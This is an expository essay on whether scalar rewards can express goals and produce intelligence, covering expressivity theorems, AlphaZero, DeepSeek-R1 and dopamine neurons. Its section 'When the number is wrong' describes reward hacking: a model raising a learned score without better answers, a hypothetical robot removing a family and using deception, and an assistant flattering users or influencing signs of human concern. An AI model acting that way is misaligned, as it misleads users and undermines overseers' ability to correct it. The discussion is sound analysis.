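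Another repair is to limit the noise that actually occurs. The owner could keep a noise account that starts at 0, gains 1 when she closes and loses 1 when she hires the band. Her reward is her profit, minus a large penalty whenever the account is overdrawn. Her best policy is then to alternate closed evenings with band evenings, which earns an average of 1.5, as the coin flip did. She only has to remember the balance. But her goal has changed. A coin might bring the band four nights in a row, which the old goal allows but the new one penalises. The penalty for being overdrawn is also finite, so she should accept a small enough chance of it in exchange for more profit.

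The noise account works because the total noise is a fact about each history, and a utility function can depend on any such fact. Expected noise is an average over all the histories that might occur, not a fact about any one of them, so even if an agent remembered everything that had ever happened to it, no reward would express the original goal.

### Avoiding risk

Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses freely between a further 0 and a further 1. Suppose the two random rewards are equally likely, and that the goal is a high average return with little variation, measured by

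mean − λ × variance

where λ says how much the agent dislikes variation. If the agent always takes the 1, its return is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the score is 1.5 − 0.25λ. If it offsets its luck by taking 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, its return is always 1, and so is its score. Offsetting is better when

1 > 1.5 − 0.25λ

which is to say, when λ is greater than 2. An agent that has forgotten the first reward can't offset it, and a reward that ignores the first result can't make offsetting better than every policy that ignores it too. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference and propose adding the first reward to the description of the state.

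That repair is incomplete. If the agent remembers the first result, a designer can write a reward that makes offsetting the best policy, but the goal still ranks other gambles in a way that violates independence. An agent with this goal prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether it gets its prize or nothing. An even chance of 2 or 0 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores 1 − λ. An even chance of 1 or 0 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.5 − 0.25λ. If λ is above ⅔, the agent prefers the gamble with the smaller prize. Memory can't make this preference fit a utility function. The preference is also hard to defend, since the larger prize is better if the agent wins and makes no difference if it loses.

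Most caution about risk doesn't have this flaw. Skalse and Abate observe that most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2,000,000. The usual explanation is that the second million does less good than the first. If the benefit of a sum were the square root of its dollar value, $900,000 would bring a benefit of 949, and the gamble would bring an average of 707. These preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms because the benefit is a utility. But they violate temporal γ-indifference, because how much good more money does depends on how much the person already has.

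Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot express this kind of caution. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every infinite sequence of states and actions in the same way, then the return from one must equal the return from the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Taking a square root does not change a return in this way, so if one reward counts dollars, no other Markov reward has a return equal to the square root of the first one's. The same is true of the other standard formulas that economists use for risk aversion.

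The theorem covers every sequence that one can write down, including those that are impossible in a given environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge an exception for tree-shaped environments, in which the agent never returns to an earlier situation. They add that a designer would need to know such an environment in detail, and that the resulting reward would not carry over to another one. Both problems are avoided if the agent remembers its total winnings and its reward for each step is the increase in the square root of that total. Winning $900,000 then gives a reward of 949 to an agent that has nothing and about 365 to one that has already won $1,100,000, and the formula is the same in every environment. As with the varied meals, this requires a larger set of states. If the agent discounts later rewards, it must also keep track of how many steps have passed.

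In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the Choquet integral, a more cautious kind of average that might replace expected value. They apply it to AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs a vast range of computable hypotheses about its environment. Some of these hypotheses eventually stop making predictions, so the agent's probabilities for what comes next can add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be interpreted either as a chance of death or as ignorance. If it is interpreted as ignorance, the Choquet integral gives the average utility under the worst set of probabilities compatible with the agent's beliefs.

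In their example, an agent chooses a reward of 1 or 2 at each step, but each choice of 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives the reward. Rewards at successive steps are weighted ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If the missing probability means death, always choosing 1 is worth 1 and always choosing 2 is worth ⅔, so the agent chooses 1. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes it will get the lowest possible reward, 1, at every step it can't predict. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses 2 even though the rewards haven't changed.

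So the Choquet integral changes how the agent treats gaps in its beliefs without changing its goal. Wyeth and Hutter also show that the Choquet value equals an ordinary expected utility once the possible outcomes include histories that stop early. Some expected utilities over those outcomes can't be written as Choquet integrals, so expected utility is more general here. Their results therefore give little reason to think that representing goals requires anything beyond expected value.

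### Strict priorities

An ambulance dispatcher might put saving lives first and consider fuel only to break ties. Suppose option A saves one life, B saves only a litre of fuel, and C saves neither. She prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. No such gamble exists, because she prefers any chance of saving a life to a litre of fuel, and with no chance of A she is left with C, which is worse than B.

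According to Bowling and colleagues, Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 and obtained utilities that are lists of numbers. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is the list of rewards in order of priority, described in the last section. Memory can't turn this list into one number, because information about the past doesn't give the dispatcher an exchange rate between the rewards.

She could approximate her priorities by counting each life as 1,000 litres. But then a 1-in-2,000 chance of saving a life is worth half a litre, so she would give up that chance to save one litre. If she raises the weight to a million litres, she would still make the same trade for any chance smaller than one in a million.

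Whether the approximation is good enough depends on what the reward is for. If the environment has finitely many states and actions and the designer only needs the reward to pick out the best policy, some weight is always high enough. Such an environment has only finitely many policies that neither randomise nor use memory, so there is a smallest non-zero difference between them in expected lives saved. The designer can choose a weight that makes this difference outweigh any possible saving of fuel, but she has to know a good deal about the environment to find it. If the reward has to rank every policy correctly, including those that randomise, no weight is high enough, because the differences in expected lives saved can be arbitrarily small.

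Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies they do find. However, a dispatcher who always put saving lives ahead of saving fuel would empty the fuel depot for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a life. If a dispatcher would refuse to do that, a reward that gives lives a large weight describes her goal better than a strict ranking does.

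### Several objectives and one number

Scalarisation means combining several objectives into one number. Skalse and Abate consider any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns under several separate rewards. They prove that if some Markov reward on the same states and actions produces the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Their proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. If such a sum depends on the policy only through the separate returns, it must be a weighted sum of those returns.

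Strict priorities and limits therefore fail, except in trivial cases such as a limit that no policy could break. Rules that count how many objectives reach their targets, or that maximise the worst of the expected returns, also fail. Suppose a student can spend a day on French, which earns her 1 mark in French and 0 in maths, or on maths, which earns her 0 in French and 1 in maths. Either choice gives a worst expected mark of 0, but tossing a coin to decide gives an expected mark of ½ in each subject. To maximise her worst expected mark, she should toss the coin, although she will get 0 in one subject however it lands. She presumably cares about the lower of the marks she actually gets. That mark is determined by each individual history, so a reward can express her goal if the agent remembers how much of each subject she has studied.

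The best-known dispute about scalarisation arose from the "reward is enough" hypothesis. David Silver and colleagues wrote that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", along with attitudes to risk and trade-offs over time. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that weighted sums rule out some reasonable compromises. For example, three jobs might score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for pay and free time. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the balanced job always scores 4, and one of the others always scores at least 5. No choice of weights selects the balanced job, even though many people would take it.

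This argument works against weighted sums, but not against single numbers in general. Multiplying pay by free time gives the balanced job 16 and the others 0. If we multiply the pay and free time that actually result, rather than their averages, the product is a utility, and a reward with enough memory can express it. Vamplew and colleagues give a better counterexample, strict priorities, which they rightly say no single number can represent.

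Vamplew and colleagues also argue that problems with several objectives are the general case, because a single reward is a list with one entry. Silver and colleagues had treated them as special cases of maximising one cumulative reward. A single reward is indeed a list with one entry, but for goals that satisfy the axioms, a longer list expresses nothing that one number could not. Lists can also create a problem in games. Games with a single payoff for each player always have an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone, but Vamplew and colleagues report that games with lists of payoffs may have none.

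Their argument from flexibility is about learning. A worker who sees pay and free time separately can learn how to get more of each, and can change course at once when a child is born and free time becomes more important. A worker who has only seen the combined score has to relearn from the new score. This is a good reason to give an agent more than one number, but it is compatible with the modelling claim, because a single reward could still express the worker's goal before and after the birth.

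Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that lists of rewards can express more than single ones. Miura counts a policy as acceptable if its expected return under each reward reaches a set minimum. One example is the "different action" goal, which the last section illustrated as wanting both pasta and curry every day. Suppose each curry earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, pasta earns 0 on both, and the minimums are 2 and −8. The discounted number of curries must then be between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9 the discounted number of meals is 10, so eating only curry gives 10 and eating only pasta gives 0, and both fail. Curry for lunch and pasta for dinner gives about 5.3, the reverse gives about 4.7, and both pass. No single Markov reward can separate the two acceptable policies from the other two unless the agent remembers what it ate for lunch.

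More generally, Miura shows that a list of this kind exists for any division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so long as none of them randomises and no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. The list never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. But it does not rank policies within each group, and Miura notes that such goals can violate independence. In the meals example, the list also fails to ensure variety. Someone who tosses a coin before every meal has an expected discounted total of 5 curries and passes, though on half of her days she eats the same dish twice. A single reward could penalise those repeats if the agent remembered its lunch.

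### Keeping a way back open

Skalse and Abate introduce "modal" goals, which concern what could happen as well as what does. The name comes from the philosophical distinction between what is the case and what could or must be. One of their examples is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started, even if it never does.

The goal of keeping a way back open fails before any of the axioms apply, because it isn't a preference over histories. Suppose two hikers cross similar bridges and walk on, seeing and doing the same things. If they had turned round, one bridge would have held and the other would have collapsed. Only one hiker kept a way back open, but their histories are identical, so no ranking of histories can place one above the other.

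Skalse and Abate prove that, in any one known environment, an ordinary Markov reward can rank all policies as a modal goal does. For the hikers, the designer would list every place with no way back and penalise going there. But Skalse and Abate also prove that no single reward works in every environment, unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible. They consider a reward built for one environment a poor substitute, because listing the places requires a detailed map, and reinforcement learning is meant to let an agent pursue a goal in an environment that nobody has mapped.

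Modal goals have practical uses. Suppose engineers train a robot in a simulation that makes a factory look slightly safer than it is. If the robot has learned only to stay out of dangerous places, it may enter one by mistake. It would have some margin for error if it had learned to stay out of places from which it could quickly get into danger.

The repair is to give the agent information about what is possible. Skalse and Abate sketch a design in which the agent learns a second task alongside its main one. The second task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the starting point, with a discount factor close to 1, so its value function is 0 in any state with no way back. The agent's main reward is multiplied by a number that rises with this value, and any step into a state with no way back gets zero reward. They have not built or tested the design, and they warn that an agent may concentrate on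 its main task and explore too little to learn what else it could do.

If the agent's current situation includes the estimate, the reward again depends only on the latest step. However, the reward is now only as good as the estimate. A hiker who wrongly believes that the bridge is sound gets full reward for crossing it. The hiker's mistake would not affect the rewards if an engineer assigned them instead, but the engineer would first have to inspect the bridges.

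### Is the hypothesis false?

Skalse and Abate first presented these results in 2022 under the title *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, and said they had disproved the hypothesis. In the 2024 version, they used a more cautious title and claimed only that Markov rewards can't express most goals of the kinds they examined. Both versions consider only Markov rewards. The later one also keeps the states, actions and discount factor fixed, and for goals with several objectives it requires the reward to rank all policies as the goal does.

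Sutton's sentence imposes none of these restrictions and leaves open how much of the past the reward can depend on. Abel and colleagues accept that their examples of inexpressible goals all result from the Markov restriction.

Without the restriction, a reward can express diminishing returns, limits on running totals, balanced compromises and, given information about what is possible, the wish to keep a way back. It still can't express limits on expected quantities, penalties for variance or strict priorities, so the 2022 paper's title is right if these are goals. Bowling and colleagues reply that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. This reply is persuasive when the preference looks like a mistake, as with the agent that would rather play for 1 than for 2, or when someone has misdescribed what they want. For example, someone might ask for a limit on the café's expected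 noise, but the actual noise is what keeps the neighbours awake.

It is less persuasive for an engineer told to run a chemical plant as cheaply as possible while keeping the probability of a fatal accident below one in a million each year. A limit on a probability is a limit on an expected quantity, and even a complete record of what happened at the plant doesn't include the probability of accidents that didn't happen. A defender of the hypothesis has to say that the engineer's real goal puts a price on accidents and that the limit is a convenient substitute for it. That may be true of whoever set the limit, but the engineer can understand and follow the instructions without knowing any such price.

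## What does machine learning show about behaviour trained on a single number?

The "reward is enough" hypothesis goes further than the claim that rewards can express goals. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed it in 2021 in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. *Reward is Enough*, a McGill University lecture based on their article, says that one can understand all the attributes of intelligence, such as perception, planning and language, as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment. It adds that this may be true of many simple rewards in many environments.

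Silver and colleagues illustrate the idea with a squirrel whose reward is a full stomach. To keep its hunger down, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, gather them, choose where to store them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Their other example is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, perhaps through occasional human inspections. The robot has to tell clean dishes from dirty ones and handle both. It also has to understand conversation so that it can predict mess, and it has to encourage young children to make less of it. On this view, a single goal explains why an agent has each of its abilities. For example, an animal needs to tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten.

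Sutton's earlier hypothesis is that every goal can be matched by some reward. "Reward is enough" claims that an agent needs the abilities of intelligence to maximise a reward. Either could be true without the other. An ambulance dispatcher with strict priorities has a goal that no single reward can express, which contradicts Sutton's hypothesis, but a squirrel still needs a memory to maximise food. Conversely, every goal might have a matching reward even if pursuing a simple reward usually led only to narrow skills.

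A squirrel in a cage with an endless supply of nuts needs very little intelligence to stay full, so the intelligence needed to maximise a reward depends on the environment. According to the McGill lecture, the natural world is rich enough, but most environments in reinforcement learning research are not. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failure on a simple environment or a weak learning method. Sutton told AIhub that reward is "enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". The reward specifies what the agent has to achieve, but not how it learns to do so. A successful program is therefore evidence for the hypothesis only to the extent that its success comes from the reward rather than from something else its designers supplied.

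### Winning at board games

Before AlphaGo, researchers writing programs for the board game Go treated shape recognition, local tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaGo's designers gave it one goal, to win as many games as possible. According to the McGill lecture, this approach gave AlphaGo a deeper grasp of all three and a more unified style of play. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

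In such games the reward is 0 until the last move, so the program relies on its value function to judge earlier moves. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and leaving aside draws and discounting, the value of a position is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A program with a 60% chance of winning is in a position worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If a strong move raises the chance to 80%, the value rises to 0.6, so the program can favour that move before receiving any reward. Sutton told AIhub that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had developed subtle notions, such as the safety of pieces, from the goal of winning alone. AlphaZero also found strategies that were new to human experts and changed how people play chess and Go.

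AlphaZero's skill depended on more than its reward. It had a simulator that applied the rules perfectly and let it play as many games as its computers could run. It played against a copy of itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. Silver and Sutton (2025) add in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that its strength grew with the size of its neural network, the amount of practice and the time it had to choose each move.

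An older machine shows how much these other ingredients matter. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) points out that a set of matchboxes can learn Hexapawn, a tiny game with six pawns, by making a move more likely if it tends to lead to a win. He considers AlphaGo and AlphaZero different from the matchboxes only in degree. But a difference in degree can be enormous, and the reward can't explain this one, because all of these systems learn from wins and losses. AlphaZero needed its reward to learn which moves were good, but the other ingredients made it so much more capable than the matchboxes.

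### A language model rewarded for correct answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran a similar experiment with language. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which began as an ordinary language model trained to predict text. Developers usually teach such a model to reason by having it imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek skipped that stage and used reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and logic.

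The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to the right format, with the reasoning set apart from the answer. A program could check the answer by comparing it with the known solution or by running the model's code on test cases. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned or how long it took.

For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training method compared their rewards. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its "advantage" is

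Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose every answer has the right format, so that only correctness matters, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to about 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. But if all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so none has an advantage over the others.

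The model's average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking a consensus over several answers raised this to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The answers also grew from hundreds of words to thousands, and the model began to go back over its work. DeepSeek found that ten words suggesting reflection, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training but was frequent after step 8,000.

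Some of this change may have other causes. Longer answers contain more words of every kind, so a higher count of reflective words doesn't by itself show that the model spent a larger share of each answer reflecting. Length and accuracy also both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length and so let the model write longer answers to earn the reward.

Pretraining contributed even more to the model's reasoning. Before receiving any reward, the model had processed 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) from web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says that the model had therefore seen many examples of written reasoning and could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning strengthened the good ones. Under the formula for the advantage, a model that never got an answer right would have nothing to learn from,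 but this one was already right about one time in six on the competition problems. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, likewise attributes the model's reasoning to pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, and describes the sources of the problems used to train it as unknown.

The behaviour a reward produces can depend on the model's earlier training. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes attempts to get the same effect from models that had already learned to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning made these models more accurate, but their responses tended to stay short and trivial.

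A reward for correct answers also failed to produce some of the behaviour DeepSeek wanted, so the company built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, using examples of readable reasoning, further supervised training and additional rewards. The two models' scores show on which tasks the first reward had been enough.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
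| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero was as good as its successor at science and almost as good at mathematics, but far worse at doing what people asked. This does not fit the idea that maximising a simple reward produces most of the abilities of intelligence. Silver and colleagues could reasonably reply that a stream of exam problems is a poor environment, since it has no people making other requests, such as for a poem, or objecting to poor answers. But this would mean that the breadth of the skills comes from the environment.

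AlphaZero showed what reward can do without human text, but only in games. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that Silver has since founded a laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, with no pretraining. They work for Sequoia, which is investing in the laboratory, and the plan they describe has not yet produced results.

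### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay is the fullest recent statement of their side's case. It divides recent AI into three eras. According to TechRepublic's summary, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, AlphaGo belongs to an era of simulation, the language model GPT-3 opened an era of human data, and a third era, the era of experience, is only beginning.

Silver and Sutton object to how developers usually reward language models, which is to have a human rater judge each answer before anyone has acted on it. The model gets no credit for an idea that is better than the rater can recognise, so the rater's understanding limits what the model can learn. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure the results of the agent's actions. A person can still supply a grounded reward, for example by baking a cake from the model's recipe and reporting how it tastes, whereas an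 expert's score from only reading the recipe would not be grounded.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a program that achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more with a system that checks proofs. Here too, training relied on more than the reward, since it also used the human proofs and the checker. Few activities have anything like a proof checker. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier programs succeeded on closed problems with one precisely defined reward, but did not progress to open-ended problems where the rewards seem many and ill-defined.

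They also acknowledge that an agent pursuing one fixed signal looks unsuitable as a general assistant. They propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps if the user wants to get fitter, or on exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. The user's reported satisfaction would adjust the network, so that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning.

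This design stays within the reward hypothesis, because the agent always maximises one number and the user's feedback can count as a single overall reward. But it is far from the squirrel example, where the reward was simple and the complexity came from the environment, because the assistant's reward depends on working out what each user wants. The essay outlines the design without testing it.

### Knowledge, language and imitation

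Glukhov, a researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, argues that reward explains much less than Silver and colleagues suppose. He begins with their definition of knowledge as information internal to the agent. An agent can hold a lot of false or irrelevant information and still act fairly well, for instance because outside constraints guide it. Which information is relevant depends on the task. An agent in a changing world also has to balance what it was built with against what it learns, and learning takes time and computation. In Glukhov's view, the agent generally can't set that balance itself, so it has to be set from outside.

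A defender of the reward hypothesis can answer part of this objection. A squirrel that spends all spring relearning what a nut looks like will eat less, so its reward already reflects the time lost to learning. But the squirrel doesn't live enough lives to find the best balance by trial and error, and instead inherits one. We can use reward to explain why that balance is good for the squirrel, but this doesn't explain how the squirrel came to have it.

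Glukhov accepts that reward might explain some simple uses of language, such as the false alarm calls capuchin monkeys give to get food from others, although even here he thinks one number can't capture the harm to the group. Literature and philosophy are harder to explain, because writers often lose more than they gain from them. Glukhov argues that if poetry has its own special reward, such as status or satisfaction, and so does every other activity, the single general reward no longer explains anything. This is a good objection to the claim that simple rewards are enough, but a weaker one to Sutton's original hypothesis, which allows a reward to be as complicated as the goal.

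The history of language models also supports Glukhov on this point. They learned language mostly by predicting the next word in human text, as the McGill lecture acknowledges. The lecture argues that prediction alone may not produce purposeful conversation. R1-Zero offers some support for that, since reward improved how it used language, though it had already learned language before training on reward began.

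Imitation raises a similar difficulty. Glukhov grants that a kitchen robot might learn by trial and error what a spotless glass looks like, but only after many attempts and with a human evaluator always present. Showing it spotless glasses would be quicker, but would bring a person's intelligence into the process. DeepSeek made the same trade-off when it gave R1 examples of readable reasoning.

Glukhov goes too far when he says that agents trained on a single reward can optimise but not invent. His example of an invention is the block code, which attaches a short summary to each block of stored data so that a computer can repair errors. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go, and it is hard to say whether that was optimising or inventing. Glukhov could reply that those strategies only improve play within fixed rules, but an engineer who designs a code also works within fixed limits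 on storage and error.

### When the number is wrong

An agent can maximise its reward and still fail to do what the designer wanted. The best-known example is a hypothetical machine, discussed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003, that maximises the number of paperclips. It would go on turning the Earth's resources into paperclips because its goal includes no stopping point. Glukhov finds the same flaw in the kitchen robot, which could achieve perfect cleanliness by getting rid of everything that makes a mess, including the pets, the children and their parents.

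DeepSeek met a milder version of this problem when it tried to make its model more helpful by training a second model to score answers as a person might. It collected 66,000 pairs of answers, had a language model judge each pair four times, kept only pairs with a clear winner, and made sure that the better answers weren't simply longer. Even so, when it trained the main model on these scores, the reward went up while performance on programming problems went down, because the model was learning to raise its score without giving better answers. DeepSeek therefore used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

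The researchers who worked with visual questions knew that R1-Zero's answers had grown longer as it improved, so they rewarded their own model for length. Its answers became much longer, but its accuracy stayed about the same. Length had been a by-product of good reasoning in R1-Zero, and rewarding length did not produce that reasoning.

These failures don't refute the modelling claim, which only requires that a suitable reward exists. In the last case a better one was obvious, since the researchers could reward correct answers alone. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in one answer because its reward ignored readability, so DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for the proportion of words in the right language. The mixing stopped getting worse, but programming ability fell slightly. R1's final reward was a sum of scores for reasoning, general quality and language, though Vamplew and colleagues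 would object that such sums rule out some reasonable compromises.

The failures also don't refute the "reward is enough" hypothesis. A robot that got rid of a whole family to keep the kitchen clean would have a terrible goal, but it would still be intelligent, since it would need excellent perception and planning, and probably some skill at deception. The example does undermine one detail, the claim that maximising cleanliness must yield the ability to coax children into making less mess, because a robot that had removed the children wouldn't need that ability.

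But "the designer chose the wrong number" can be used to excuse any failure. Glukhov observes that each repair needs an intelligent person who already knows what the robot must not do, and that a new pet or a toddler may call for further repairs. The earlier recipe of giving the agent a reward of 1 for every prescribed action needs no repairs, but only because the designer has done all the thinking. A simpler reward leaves more for the agent to work out, but is also more likely to omit something that matters. The claim that "reward is enough" is interesting only if some rewards are simple enough to write down and still good enough to pursue. Winning is such a reward in chess, but there is apparently no such reward for keeping a kitchen clean.

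Sometimes the goal itself may be the problem. DeepSeek says it is difficult to construct a reliable reward for tasks such as writing. A suitable reward may exist but be hard to write down. Or experienced readers might insist that some pairs of essays can't be compared, in which case no single number could represent their judgments. A misbehaving program looks the same in both cases, so we would have to study the readers to find out which explanation is right.

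Silver and Sutton propose correcting a bad reward when it starts to go wrong. Managers already do this when they see staff gaming a sales target and change it. Similarly, signs of human concern could change the paperclip machine's reward before the machine used up the planet. They admit that this is not guaranteed to work. People must notice the problem in time, and the agent must not learn to influence the signs of concern instead of their cause. For example, a fitness assistant rewarded for reported satisfaction might learn that flattery raises the reports faster than exercise does.

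### From machines to people

Sutton told AIhub that people may be "just reward maximisers", though very complicated ones in a very complicated world, and that he does not find this demeaning. He cited AlphaZero and biological evolution as evidence that a simple goal can lead to great complexity.

We can't reject the descriptive claim merely because human behaviour seems too rich to come from a single number, since a reward for winning can lead to original strategies in Go. But these examples don't show that reward produced human behaviour. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) makes a related complaint about the "reward is enough" article, which it argues repeatedly notes that observed solutions are consistent with reward but offers no specific evidence that reward is responsible.

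DeepSeek's own work shows why behaviour consistent with reward training is weak evidence that a model was trained that way. After training R1, the company taught six smaller models to reason by having them imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that had led to correct answers. The smaller models received no reward, yet they reasoned better than the ordinary versions. Reward had shaped the model that produced the examples, but the smaller models learned by copying. Someone who saw only their answers could easily conclude that they too had learned by trial and error. Similarly, we can't tell just from seeing a woman check her sums whether she learned to do so because she got better marks, because her father did it, or because a teacher told her to.

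Even when reward shaped a behaviour, the agent need not be seeking reward now. After training, R1-Zero gets no points for a correct answer, but it still goes back over its work. Likewise, a man whose parents praised him for washing his hands may keep washing them decades after the praise stopped. Reward would explain how he got the habit, but that doesn't mean he washes his hands to maximise a reward.

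Another difference is that DeepSeek's engineers wrote R1-Zero's reward and can state it exactly, whereas Sutton admits that, for people, "we don't know what our rewards are". He suspects that they include understanding the world for its own sake, as well as food and drink. If we may choose the reward after seeing the behaviour, some reward will always fit, because we can assign a high number to whatever the person did. To test the descriptive claim, we need to identify a person's reward independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain, perhaps by finding a signal in the brain. Alternatively, we could infer a reward from some of their choices and use it to predict others.

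## Does the brain compute a single reward signal?

The best-known candidate for a reward signal in the brain is the activity of dopamine neurons, which are cells in the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine in many other brain regions. Their activity resembles the error in a prediction of reward, a quantity used in reinforcement learning, rather than reward itself.

### How the error moves from the food to the sound

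Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, explains this kind of error with Sutton's example of a weather forecast. If a forecaster says on Monday that the chance of rain on Saturday is 90%, and by Tuesday she puts it at 60%, she can already conclude that Monday's figure was too high. She doesn't have to wait until Saturday. Temporal-difference learning treats reward in the same way. It compares each prediction with the next one, plus any reward that arrives in between:

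δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the value that the agent predicted for its present situation, r is the reward it then receives, and V(next) is the value it predicts for the situation that follows. The error δ (delta) is positive when things go better than predicted and negative when they go worse. Niv (2009), in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, derives the rule by which the agent learns from it:

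new V(now) = old V(now) + ηδ

The learning rate η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error by which the agent corrects its prediction.

Suppose a rat hears a sound and then gets food worth 10. Let η be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let all predictions start at 0. The rat can't tell when the next sound is coming, so assume the silence before it always has a value of 0. When the sound starts, the error is V(sound) − 0. When the food arrives, the error is 10 − V(sound), because the rat expects nothing more on that trial.

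| Trial | Error at the sound | Error at the food | Value of the sound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 9.38 | 0.62 | 9.69 |

The error moves from the food to the sound, although the food is as rewarding as before. If the experimenter withholds the food on the sixth trial, the error at the time it was due is 0 − 9.69 = −9.69.

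If there is a pause between the sound and the food, the error moves back towards the sound over several trials. On the first trial, only the pause gains value. On the second, an error occurs when the sound ends and the pause begins, and on the third, an error of 2.5 occurs when the sound starts. A cue can therefore gain value by predicting another cue. Niv gives the example of money, which people learn to value because it predicts things such as food and shelter.

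*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes blocking, which is evidence that animals learn from prediction errors. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, experimenters add a sound to the light and continue to give food afterwards. The rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food completely and there is no error to learn from.

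### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

Schultz and his co-authors compared the algorithm with earlier recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. The neurons were in two areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. In one task a small light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and a drop of fruit juice followed.

Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its usual rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. These patterns match the errors in the rat example: a positive error at an unexpected reward, a positive error at the cue after learning, and a negative error when an expected reward does not come.

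The dip is especially good evidence that the neurons respond to predictions, because nothing happened outside the animal at that moment. Further experiments confirmed that timing matters, as the neurons again fired in response to juice when it came half a second earlier or later than usual. Findings about animal behaviour had inspired temporal-difference learning, so it was bound to resemble animal learning in some ways, but nobody had designed it to match the firing of individual cells.

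The responses were also fairly uniform. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed each type of response, and they reacted the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. This suggested that the brain broadcasts a single number for how much better or worse things are going than expected. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes dopamine neurons as sending "a global reward signal" to the striatum, a region involved in learning and action, and to the frontal cortex.

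Schultz and colleagues already doubted in 1997 that one number could be enough. An animal that receives only a single error signal can't tell which kind of reward was better than expected, so it may learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They thought other parts of the brain must keep track of such details. They also noted that puffs of air and drops of salt water did not produce the same bursts of dopamine activity as rewards, so dopamine seemed to carry information about pleasant events but not unpleasant ones.

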